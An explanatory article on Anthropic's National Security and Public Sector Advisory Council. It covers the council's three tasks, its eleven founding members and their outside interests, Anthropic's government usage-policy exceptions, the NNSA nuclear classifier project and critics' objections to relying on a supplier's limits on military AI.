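# Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council

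## What the council is and what Anthropic asked it to do

Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council is a group of eleven people recruited to advise the AI company on work with the United States government and close allies. Anthropic (2025) announced the council on 27 August 2025. The founding members include two former senators and people who held senior posts in defense, intelligence, nuclear security and justice under presidents of both parties.

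Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI models, and is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, that it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026). A board of directors is formally in charge of the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The summary of corporate control on the prospectus's cover describes the board,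 the trust and a special share that gives a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, but does not mention the council.

### The three tasks

In its announcement, Anthropic stated a general aim for the council: to help the US government and closely allied democracies build and keep technological advantages over their rivals. It then set out three tasks in two sentences. Anthropic gave no examples of what a member would do on any of them, so the illustrations below are inferences from the wording and from the members' careers.

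Anthropic asked the council to help find and develop "high-impact applications" that strengthen American and allied capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. The council includes a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, who could tell engineers which parts of defending a network take the most staff time and what a model would have to get right before an agency relied on it. Someone from the intelligence agencies could explain where a fluent but mistaken summary would do the most damage. A former director of a national laboratory could say which research problems are worth trying.

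This is product development for a particular kind of customer, which makes it closer to sales than to safety. Anthropic could build on Claude Gov, a set of Claude models it had already released for US national security customers. *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council to Guide AI Use* (Werner, 2025) adds that 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had access to Claude. Safety is still relevant, because a person who knows the work can also see where a model should not do it, but Anthropic asked for applications with impact in this part of the text.

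Anthropic also asked members to help "deepen" its public-private partnerships, a term that covers very different arrangements. One was a July 2025 agreement under which the US Department of Defense may spend up to $200 million. Another was a joint project on AI safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Anthropic had also offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, which is closer to a trial offer than to a contract or a joint project. An adviser could help with any of these by explaining how an agency makes decisions and who inside it has to agree, or by making an introduction. The task is therefore mainly about government relations, but it becomes a sales task when the partnership is a contract, and it can become a safety task when the partnership resembles the nuclear one.

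The remaining task is to help develop industry standards that promote a "race to the top" in national security applications, in which companies compete to behave well instead of cutting corners to keep up. An adviser might help draft a rule on how to test a model before it goes into a classified system, or on which decisions need human approval, and then argue for that rule to other companies and the government. This task bears more directly on safety than the other two. It could also benefit Anthropic commercially, since a company that helps write a standard will usually find it easy to meet. Anthropic wanted the race to produce applications that were both "impactful" and "responsible", but didn't say which should take priority if the two conflict.

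### What the wording leaves out

Each task has the council help Anthropic. The two sentences describing the tasks don't oblige Anthropic to do anything for the council, such as bring it decisions or answer its objections. They also lack the terms one would expect in a supervisory body's remit. In a nearly verbatim reprint, Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, the words "veto" and "publication" do not appear in the tasks or in the list of members that follows. "Review" appears only in the name of a government commission on which two members sit. The closest thing to "oversight" is a statement that one of the senators, Jon Tester, used to oversee the defense budget. The tasks also don't mention Anthropic's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, although that policy determines which government uses the company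 will accept.

These would have been substantial commitments. A right of review would mean that certain decisions reach the council before they take effect. Oversight would normally mean access to information Anthropic might prefer to keep private. Publication would let outsiders compare the advice with what Anthropic then did.

Anthropic's press release did not describe the council's tasks in terms of independence or of checking the company. The omission is probably meaningful, because Anthropic uses such language freely when it applies. In its 2026 notice that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic called the trust independent and described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Anthropic could still have granted the council powers in a document that it keeps private.

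### How the press read the announcement

In the first Reuters report, Akash Sriram emphasized Anthropic's aim of deepening its ties with Washington and allied governments. Sriram described this as part of AI companies' growing efforts to shape policy, and noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar dedicated council, though both were increasing their contacts with governments.

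In the Reuters report, Sriram wrote that the council would advise on bringing AI into sensitive government operations while shaping standards for "security, ethics and compliance", but did not attribute that phrase to anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic's written description of the tasks uses neither "ethics" nor "compliance"; the only comparable word is "responsible". The phrase may be a fair interpretation of Anthropic's line about standards, but quoting it as the council's remit would give the members a wider role than Anthropic did in writing.

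Luke James offered a more commercial reading in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. James thought the council looked like a way for Anthropic to secure a lasting place in a national security market that has a lot of money and needs a lot of computing power. James based this partly on Anthropic's existing government work, including the Pentagon agreement, which Google, OpenAI and xAI had matched with their own, the $1 offer, and Claude Gov, which declines fewer requests involving classified material than the ordinary models do. Advanced processors were also scarce in 2025 and export rules were hard to predict, and James suggested that recruits from the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would help Anthropic obtain hardware and more flexibility on policy. In James's account, the company stood to gain steady contracts,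 priority access to chips and a role in writing public-sector standards, but risked alienating some users and taking on political liabilities.

James's point about contracts fits the announcement reasonably well, but the one about chips is more speculative. None of the council's three tasks mentions computing power, and James inferred the motive from where some of the members used to work. A former head of the nuclear security agency is at least as useful for nuclear security as for computing power, and Anthropic was already working with that agency on nuclear security.

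Werner, writing for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, took the most favorable view, that a bipartisan group of experts would help shape the responsible use of AI in government. Anthropic presented the council in much the same way. All three writers relied on the same short text, and none quoted a member or anyone who had watched the council at work. Their articles are therefore weak evidence of which purpose Anthropic had in mind, though they are good evidence of the range of purposes the text allows.

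### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Better evidence would have to come from how the council operates, and little about that is public. As of early December 2026 there is no known public charter, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic must consult the council about anything. They also cannot tell what members are paid, how long their terms last or how often they meet, if they meet as a body at all. The list of founding members does not identify a chair. No advice from the council has been published, even in summary, and Anthropic has not publicly identified any decision it made or dropped because of the council.

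The most important missing detail may be whether and how council members are paid. An unpaid adviser, one on a retainer and one who holds shares have different incentives to tell a company what it would rather not hear. Anthropic has said that the trust's members hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. It has also said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and it has named the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, belongs to both bodies, so the trust's rule against equity covers him. There is no comparable public statement about pay or equity for the other ten council members.

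None of this is evidence of anything improper, since companies often keep the terms of advisory boards private. But because the council's conduct isn't public, people who argue over its purpose have to reason from its membership and from what Anthropic did in the same period.

### Changes since 2025

When Anthropic launched the council, it wrote that it looked forward to naming additional members "in the coming months", as its research and its partnerships with public institutions advanced. More than fifteen months later, there is no known announcement of a twelfth member. The launch announcement on Anthropic's website still gave the number as eleven in September 2026, but this is weak evidence that nobody had joined, since companies seldom rewrite old press releases.

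A stronger reason to think the council has not grown is that Anthropic publicizes similar changes at the trust. It announced Bernanke's arrival. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first global affairs officer, Anthropic explained the move and wrote that the trust would select a successor. In October it announced that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had become a trustee (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). Since Anthropic wanted attention for the council's first eleven advisers, it would probably have announced any later ones too.

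Anthropic kept recruiting people with government experience, but for other roles. In May 2026 it hired James Baker as "strategist-in-residence". According to Defense One (2026), Baker had led the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, from 2015 to 2025, and would now lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. His career would have suited the council well, as Anthropic had described it. He joined while federal agencies were ending their use of Claude on President Trump's orders. In July, Teresa Carlson, a veteran of the federal technology business, became Anthropic's global head of public sector (Petersen, 2026). With Cuéllar's move in August, Anthropic had made three senior government-facing appointments in four months, all outside the council. It may have decided that it needed people with day-to-day duties more than additional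 advisers, or it may equally have wanted both. There is no public explanation.

It is unclear whether the council is still active. The best available evidence is the biography of one member, Mike Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Michael Kuiken*, a page for its 2026 reporting cycle, lists council membership among his current roles. His Hoover Institution page did too as of August 2026. But the two pages share their wording, which was already on the commission's page in November 2025, so they count as a single statement that nobody has withdrawn. This is some evidence that the council still formally exists, but it does not show that the council has met or advised anyone recently. Anthropic is not known to have announced that it closed the council.

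Little is on record about the council's work, so its purpose can be read in three ways, and more than one could be true. The first is that Anthropic wanted agencies to use Claude responsibly, and sought advice from people who know from experience how government uses powerful tools and how that use goes wrong. The second is that Anthropic wanted a larger share of government business, and the members could help because they understand what agencies need and how they buy. The third is that Anthropic wanted access to the officials and lawmakers who decide matters that affect the company.

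## Who the eleven founding members are

Every founding member had worked for the federal government, and five of the eleven had left it less than eight months before Anthropic announced the council. The careers below come mainly from short biographies that Anthropic issued and Intelligence Community News reprinted. The biographies seldom include the date someone left office, so the dates come from the public record of each office. Outside posts are as of August 2025 unless the table gives a later date.

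| Member | Last senior office and date of leaving | Party or administration served | Field | Outside posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | US senator for Missouri, January 2023 | Republican | Congress | Boards of Tenet Healthcare and Nightwing; HB Strategies; by 2026 also advisory boards of Microsoft and Airwallex |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA, January 2025 | Obama and Biden administrations | Intelligence | Lecturer, Yale Law School |
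| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, late 2000s | Republican senator | Foreign policy | Center for a New American Security; Trilateral Commission; Long-Term Benefit Trust (all as of November 2026) |
| Christopher Fonzone | Assistant attorney general, January 2025 | Obama and Biden administrations | Law | None listed |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, November 2020 | First Trump administration | Nuclear security | Chief executive, Wolverine Global |
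| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson, date not announced | First Trump administration; Republican speaker | Congress | VEON; US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, January 2025 | Biden administration | Nuclear security | None listed |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, date not announced | Democratic senator | Congress | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
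| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity, National Security Agency, spring 2025 | Career civil servant | Cybersecurity | None listed |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense, June 2019 | First Trump administration | Defense management | Boards of Leidos and CAE; chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems until December 2025 |
| Jon Tester | US senator for Montana, January 2025 | Democrat | Congress | University of Chicago Institute of Politics; MSNBC |

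### Members from Congress

Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, retired from the Senate in January 2023 after 26 years in Congress. He sat on the Senate's intelligence committee and had earlier been the House Republicans' whip, who counts votes and persuades undecided members. Few people at an AI company would know how a classified program gets through a committee, or why a lawmaker who likes the program might still vote against funding it.

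Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, left the Senate in January 2025 after losing his seat. He had chaired the subcommittee that writes the annual defense spending bill, and according to Anthropic's biography, he oversaw $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. He could explain what evidence Congress wants before it funds a new technology, and what makes it stop funding one. When he joined the council, he was also a fellow at the University of Chicago and a television political analyst.

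Mike Kuiken and Josh Hodges advised congressional leaders. Kuiken worked for Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats. Anthropic did not say when Kuiken left that job, but by August 2025 he was a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, and an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and American competitiveness. He specializes in the overlap of defense policy and technology, so he could explain to Anthropic how Congress turns a broad worry about China into a bill.

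Hodges had the same kind of job on the Republican side, under House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson became speaker in October 2023, so Hodges must have left less than two years before the council began. During Trump's first term, he handled Latin America and the Caribbean for the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. By August 2025 he was director of corporate affairs and adviser to the chair at VEON, a telecommunications group based in Dubai.

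### Intelligence, law and foreign policy

David S. Cohen was deputy director of the CIA from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2021 to January 2025. Before his first term, he ran the Treasury office that uses sanctions and financial intelligence against terrorist groups and hostile states. He would know how senior officials decide whether a report is solid enough to act on. He was also the CIA's acting director for two months in early 2021, the only part of his career that fits Tom's Hardware's statement that the council included a former intelligence chief. He was teaching at Yale Law School when he joined the council.

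Dave Luber retired from the National Security Agency in spring 2025, after a 38-year civil service career. He had led the agency's cybersecurity work and served as executive director of US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. Someone in those jobs learns how foreign hackers behave once they are inside a network, and how the government warns a company about an attack without revealing how it found out. Even a private firm with good security staff sees only part of this.

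Christopher Fonzone led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows, until January 2025. He had earlier been the top lawyer in the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, and legal adviser to the National Security Council under Obama. He would know how government lawyers judge a proposed surveillance program, and how much leeway they find in a restriction its drafters thought was firm. That could be the most useful knowledge on the council, because Anthropic has to write and enforce a usage policy.

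Richard Fontaine is the only member whose main job in 2025 was running a think tank, the Center for a New American Security. He had advised McCain on foreign policy, and Anthropic says he also worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. He can tell a company how foreign policy officials in both parties will react to an argument about technology. In November 2026 he still ran the think tank, according to Jacobin, and was still a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's biography calls him executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for officials, executives and academics from North America, Europe and East Asia, but Jacobin reports more precisely that he directs its North American group.

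### Nuclear weapons and the Pentagon

Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby both ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). They were its only Senate-confirmed heads from February 2018 to January 2025. Anthropic's existing project with the agency probably explains why such a small council includes two former NNSA heads.

They bring somewhat different knowledge. Gordon-Hagerty, who held the post under Trump until November 2020, spent much of her career on nuclear security and counterterrorism, so she could tell a company which questions about nuclear material should worry it and which are ordinary physics. She later served on a congressional commission on US nuclear strategy, and by 2025 was chief executive of Wolverine Global. Hruby, who served under Biden until January 2025, had earlier directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories.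 Her fields are weapons science, arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. She knows how a laboratory tests a system that must not fail, and what it takes to bring new software into secret research.

Patrick Shanahan was deputy secretary of defense from 2017 and acting secretary from January to June 2019, when he withdrew from consideration for the permanent job. He had already spent three decades at Boeing, so he knew defense purchasing as both a seller and a buyer. *The Honourable Patrick M. Shanahan*, a biography on the website of CAE, a company he helps direct, emphasizes his "customer-side experience". He could help an AI company understand why the Pentagon may take years to buy a product it liked in a trial.

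Shanahan also has the clearest link to AI of anyone on the list. In 2018 he established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office meant to spread AI through the armed forces, and according to Leidos' *Patrick M. Shanahan*, he also oversaw the writing of the department's AI strategy. He therefore has experience setting up AI programs from the top of a very large organization, which is a different skill from knowing how a model works or how to test one.

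### Outside interests

Shanahan has the most direct ties to the defense industry. He sits on the boards of Leidos, a large supplier of technology services to the US government, and CAE, a Canadian company that makes flight simulators and trains military and civilian pilots. He joined both boards in 2022, and both companies still list him. When Anthropic announced the council, he was also running Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for Boeing's 737. That job ended in December 2025. Boeing completed its purchase of the company on 8 December (Boeing, 2025).

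As a director of Leidos, Shanahan owes a duty to the company. The agencies Anthropic wants as customers often buy AI through contractors like Leidos, which choose a model and build a system around it. Shanahan's knowledge of how those choices are made is part of why his advice is valuable, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to be careful with any advice that involves Leidos. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general investigated a similar concern, a complaint that he had favored Boeing while in office, and cleared him.

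Blunt has the longest list of outside posts. He is on the boards of Nightwing, which sells cyber and intelligence services to the government, and Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company. Milken Institute's *Roy Blunt* shows that by 2026 he was also on advisory boards for Microsoft and Airwallex, a payments company. Microsoft sells AI to the same government customers that Anthropic is trying to reach, so Blunt advises two companies that may compete for the same contracts. The biography also lists an Anthropic advisory board among his current posts. It does not name the council, but he is not known to sit on any other Anthropic advisory body, so this adds a little to the evidence that the council still formally exists.

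He also chairs an advisory group at HB Strategies, a lobbying firm that his son Andy founded and that has since renamed itself Hartley Blunt Strategies. When Blunt joined in 2023, The Missouri Times' *U.S. Senator Roy Blunt Joining Husch Blackwell Strategies*, which uses the firm's original name, described the group's work as giving policy advice, assessing a client's "government risk" and helping clients find their way around Washington. Andy Blunt told The Missouri Times in *Husch Blackwell Strategies Goes Independent* that the firm had grown from 42 clients in 2018 to more than 400. Some of those clients will probably want things from government that Anthropic does not. The group's work, as described, also resembles what a company might want from a former senator on an advisory council, although Anthropic described the council's tasks in other terms.

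Blunt may also have been advising an intelligence agency until some point in 2025. HB Strategies' *Senator Roy Blunt* (2025), a biography from May, lists him as chair of the advisory board of the agency that analyzes satellite images for the military and the intelligence services. Three months later, Anthropic's biography described it as a former post. Firms are often slow to update such pages, so he could have stepped down well before May.

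Hodges and Kuiken raise a different concern because they hold public posts. Both were members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission when they joined the council. Congress created the commission to investigate how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. Its subjects include limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has publicly argued for strict limits. The two men were therefore advising Congress on questions in which Anthropic had a stake while also advising Anthropic. There is no sign that this changed any recommendation, and the commission has ten other members. Hodges' work for VEON, a foreign telecommunications company, gives him another interest.

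Cohen, Fontaine and Tester had posts in teaching, research or broadcasting, where a conflict over government contracts is less likely. The biographies of Fonzone, Hruby and Luber list no current outside posts. The three may have had none, or Anthropic may have chosen to describe only their time in government.

### Counting by party and by field

Anthropic called the group bipartisan, and the members' party ties support that. Five have ties to Republicans (Blunt, Fontaine, Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan) and five to Democrats (Cohen, Fonzone, Hruby, Kuiken and Tester). Luber was a career civil servant. Fontaine is the hardest to place, because his Republican tie is to a senator who died in 2018 and he has since spent years at a think tank that works with both parties. If he counts as neutral, four members have Republican ties, five have Democratic ties and two are neutral.

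These ties of employment are a rough guide to anyone's politics. Hruby worked for Biden, but she had spent most of her career as an engineer in the national laboratories. Press summaries made the party balance sound slightly more even than it was. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* says appointees held top legal and nuclear roles under both parties. That is right for the nuclear roles, but Fonzone, the only member who had held a top legal post, did so under Democratic presidents.

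The imbalance between the parties is larger in how recently members had served in government. Four of the five people tied to Democrats left office in January 2025, when Biden's term and Tester's both ended. Among the Republicans, Shanahan had been out of government for six years, Gordon-Hagerty for almost five and Blunt for two and a half. Anthropic therefore got its most recent knowledge of the agencies mainly from Democratic appointees and Luber, while a Republican administration was in power. Nobody on the list had held a political appointment in Trump's second administration. Hodges was probably the closest to those in charge, since his former boss was still speaker.

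Four members came from Congress, two as senators and two as senior aides. Two came from nuclear security, and one each from intelligence, cybersecurity, law, foreign policy and defense management. Some fit more than one group. Fontaine also worked on Capitol Hill, which would raise the congressional count to five, and Fonzone could as easily count under intelligence. Nearly all made their names in national security, although the council's title also covers the public sector. Blunt's background is the closest to the rest of government, because he was for years the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that funds health and education. None of the eleven is listed as having run a benefits, tax or health agency.

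### What the roster can show about the council's purpose

The announced biographies list no machine-learning or AI safety researchers. Hruby and Shanahan are engineers and Luber knows computer security, but the council would have had to rely on Anthropic's own staff to learn what Claude can do and how it fails. This gap is weak evidence about the company's motives, because Anthropic already employs many AI researchers and lacked people who had run an intelligence agency or a nuclear laboratory. It matters more because it left the council poorly placed to check the company's technical claims, though its members could still tell Anthropic how government works.

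Some other absences are harder to explain if Anthropic mainly wanted advice on responsible use. The biographies show nobody from a civil liberties group and no former inspector general, who would have investigated an agency from within. Fonzone partly fills the gap because his job was to say what the law permits, but public complaints about government systems often concern lawful practices. The council also has no former official of an allied government, though Anthropic wanted to help close allies as well as the United States.

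Most of the members' careers would suit more than one purpose. Shanahan could warn Anthropic that commanders will trust a system too much, explain which office has the money to buy it, or call a former colleague, and his biography doesn't show which of these Anthropic wanted from him. Luber and Hruby make more sense as sources of expertise than as people who could arrange access to Congress, while two former senators would be an odd choice for a group that only gave technical advice. Anthropic probably wanted several kinds of help, but the list doesn't show how much it wanted each kind, or which it got. The list also includes only those who accepted, and Anthropic may have invited people with quite different backgrounds who declined.

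Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that the members Anthropic's trust has chosen indicate what the company thinks is good for humanity, and he takes Fontaine's place there as a sign that Anthropic is growing closer to the national security establishment. That inference is somewhat persuasive for the trust, which has a very broad purpose and could have drawn its members from almost anywhere. It is less persuasive for the council, because Anthropic set out to recruit national security advisers for it.

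Anthropic's announcement, as reprinted by Intelligence Community News, does not quote any of the members on why they joined. The closest evidence is a remark about Fontaine by Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, in the notice Anthropic published when Fontaine became a trustee. Shah said Fontaine's national security experience would help in guiding the company through the effects of powerful AI on global security. He was explaining Fontaine's appointment to the trust, which happened before the council existed.

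## The view that the council gives expert advice on responsible government use

Shah's reason for wanting Fontaine on the trust is also a good reason to think Anthropic wanted the council for its advice. Government work raises questions that outsiders can't judge well. An engineer in San Francisco can read the law on surveillance, but probably doesn't know how an agency applies it, and can't see the secret material that Claude would handle. People who have run the agencies know the missions, the classified setting and the law. With their help, a company should be able to write limits that stop dangerous uses without stopping useful ones.

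Anthropic made parts of this argument itself before the council launched. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), published twelve days before the launch, it promised to keep evaluating its rules with outside policymakers, subject experts and civil society. Six days later, it wrote that the secrecy around nuclear weapons makes their risks hard for a private company to assess alone. Werner, writing from outside the company, took the same view of the council.

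### Why a safety-minded company would want national security work

The view also needs an explanation of why a company that worries about the dangers of AI would want military customers. Anthropic's chief executive gave one during a dispute over the terms of its Pentagon contract, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon). Amodei (2026) called it existentially important to use AI to defend the United States and other democracies and to defeat their autocratic adversaries. The reasoning seems to be that autocracies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so a democracy that held back would be vulnerable to them.

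Amodei said Anthropic had acted on this belief by putting Claude on classified networks, arguing for strict export controls on chips, and cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He said cutting off those firms cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

He also argued that AI can damage a democracy from within, and refused two uses. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defense, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them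 more reliable.

For people who accept this argument, national security work is part of the safety mission. They fear that an autocracy will have the best AI, and also that a democracy will misuse its own. A supplier has more influence over the second danger if the government is its customer. In an earlier post on government access to Claude, Anthropic called working with governments essential to a safe transition to "transformative AI". A council of former officials would suit a company that wanted to help the government and to know when to refuse its requests.

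The argument depends on the leading democracy continuing to respect democratic limits, and Amodei was writing because the Pentagon wanted two such limits removed. The argument also gives Anthropic a principled reason to do something profitable. Amodei's account of the revenue Anthropic gave up is some evidence that he believes the argument, but someone who only wanted contracts could have set up the same council.

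### Nuclear risk

Anthropic's best example of government expertise improving a safeguard is a nuclear classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless. Because the same physics applies to reactors and bombs, Claude would fail engineering students if it refused the whole subject and might help someone build a weapon if it answered everything. Much of the knowledge about which details matter is secret.

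Anthropic and the NNSA began assessing Claude for this risk in April 2024, while Hruby still ran the agency. No known source describes her role in the tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public that November, a month after President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings.

NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers out of it. From what they learned, they listed signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

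The NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier without sharing their real data, because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations. They used artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

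In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons query, about 73% of the test prompts must have been dangerous, whereas most real traffic is harmless. If the test used around 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. The result is less reassuring than it seems, because a rate that high would produce many false alarms among real users.

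The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on a share of real Claude traffic. A further step, in which an AI system summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well in practice, but gave no detection rate for real traffic. The company planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

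This is close to the task Anthropic later gave council members, which was to support industry standards. But the council did not produce the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's announcement on 21 August 2025, six days before Anthropic announced the council. Anthropic got the expertise from serving NNSA staff, who had access to current secrets and could check the results.

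Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of the project was "bridging the gap" between a national security agency and a private company, rather than anything technical. Hruby and Gordon-Hagerty used to lead the NNSA, so they know what it can share and whom a company would have to persuade. They might be able to help Anthropic repeat the project for another kind of risk or with another agency.

### Surveillance, intelligence and the usage policy

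The main safeguard in surveillance and intelligence is a set of written rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to all users and prohibits using Claude to develop weapons, track people without their consent, suggest whom the police should arrest, or identify content for a government to censor. Read literally, these rules would stop an intelligence agency from doing much of its job, because foreign targets do not consent to being watched.

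Anthropic therefore allows exceptions. It may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. Good advice could matter here because Anthropic makes that judgment itself. However, the clause predates the council and was already in the June 2024 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

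Anthropic has said that its first exceptions under this clause let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law permits it. Its examples were work against human traffickers, the detection of sabotage and hidden influence campaigns, and early warning of military action. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. Anthropic initially limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its system for matching precautions to a model's dangers.

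Government use seems to have widened since then. In February 2026, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, among other things, and neither is obviously foreign intelligence analysis. He also wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He was addressing the two points in dispute, so his statement does not show that Anthropic had waived all its other bans. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell which bans apply to which agency.

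Someone like Fonzone or Cohen could help most with the boundary between foreign and domestic intelligence. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, who explained why that boundary is hard to keep to. Agencies that monitor foreign targets also pick up Americans' messages, because communications travel through global networks. They can also buy commercial data that mixes the records of Americans and foreigners. If an analyst runs a model over either collection, the model will process information about Americans even when the mission is foreign. A contract that permits "foreign intelligence analysis" therefore leaves open what should happen to those records. A former general counsel for the intelligence agencies would know to ask about this and would know which answers an agency could accept.

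Anthropic's surveillance rules were already strict by industry standards. Gizmodo relayed a report that they had fewer exceptions than competitors' rules, and cited OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring" as an example of wording that may allow any monitoring the law permits. In its August 2025 revision, Anthropic reworded its law enforcement rules to make them clearer but said it had not changed what they allowed.

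The next revision is the only one that the council could have influenced from the start. Anthropic published it on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. The new text states that the weapons ban covers software for targeting and fire control, and that customers may not put weapons on drones. The ban on tracking people without consent covers analysis of old data as well as live monitoring, and the text lists facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. Anthropic kept the clause on government contracts, so it can still negotiate exceptions.

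Anthropic also gave itself more discretion in enforcing the rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new wording and found that the company may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the earlier text referred to violations it had learned of. It can also respond more mildly, with a warning or a limit on use. A new paragraph states that the policy does not categorically exclude any industry, which suggests that a weapons manufacturer could use Claude to run its payroll but not to work on its missiles.

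Some of the rules concern ordinary public services. An agency that uses Claude to recommend who should receive benefits, or what someone's immigration status should be, must have a qualified person review the recommendation and tell the individual that AI was involved. It can skip the review when it grants a benefit in full, but not when it reduces one. These rules could affect far more people than the exceptions for intelligence agencies, but they fall outside the members' main experience.

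No known source links the council to any of these rules or to any other specific safeguard. Anthropic attributed the 2026 revision to Claude's new capabilities, customer feedback and the misuse it had observed. Neither the usage policy nor Anthropic's account of the classifier mentions the council. The launch announcement, as Intelligence Community News reprinted it, names no safeguard that members would work on. Members may have commented on drafts in private, and companies rarely credit advisers for individual clauses, so the lack of a link is only weak evidence that they contributed nothing. But people who hold the expert-advice view have no known example of a limit that the council improved.

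### Objections from critics of military AI

Critics doubt that a supplier's policy can secure responsible use, even if the council gives excellent advice. Toh told Hendrix that the 2026 dispute showed the limits of relying on a company to enforce constitutional and legal restrictions on the Defense Department. He wants Congress to write those rules. He pointed out that the department has not banned fully autonomous weapons and only has a process for senior leaders to review them. Congress has required the department to report when it waives its safeguards for developing such weapons, which Toh considers the bare minimum.

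A government that dislikes one supplier's limits can also turn to another supplier. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that his department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and defined responsible AI as accurate tools used securely and within the law. On that definition, Anthropic should not add limits of its own, even if its advisers understand the mission well.

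The usual reply is that Congress has not acted. Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, and until it does, a contract may be the only way to limit it. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have a strict policy and get expert help writing it. But it doesn't resolve Toh's complaint that the public should not have to depend on a private contract, which the company and the government can renegotiate without asking anyone else.

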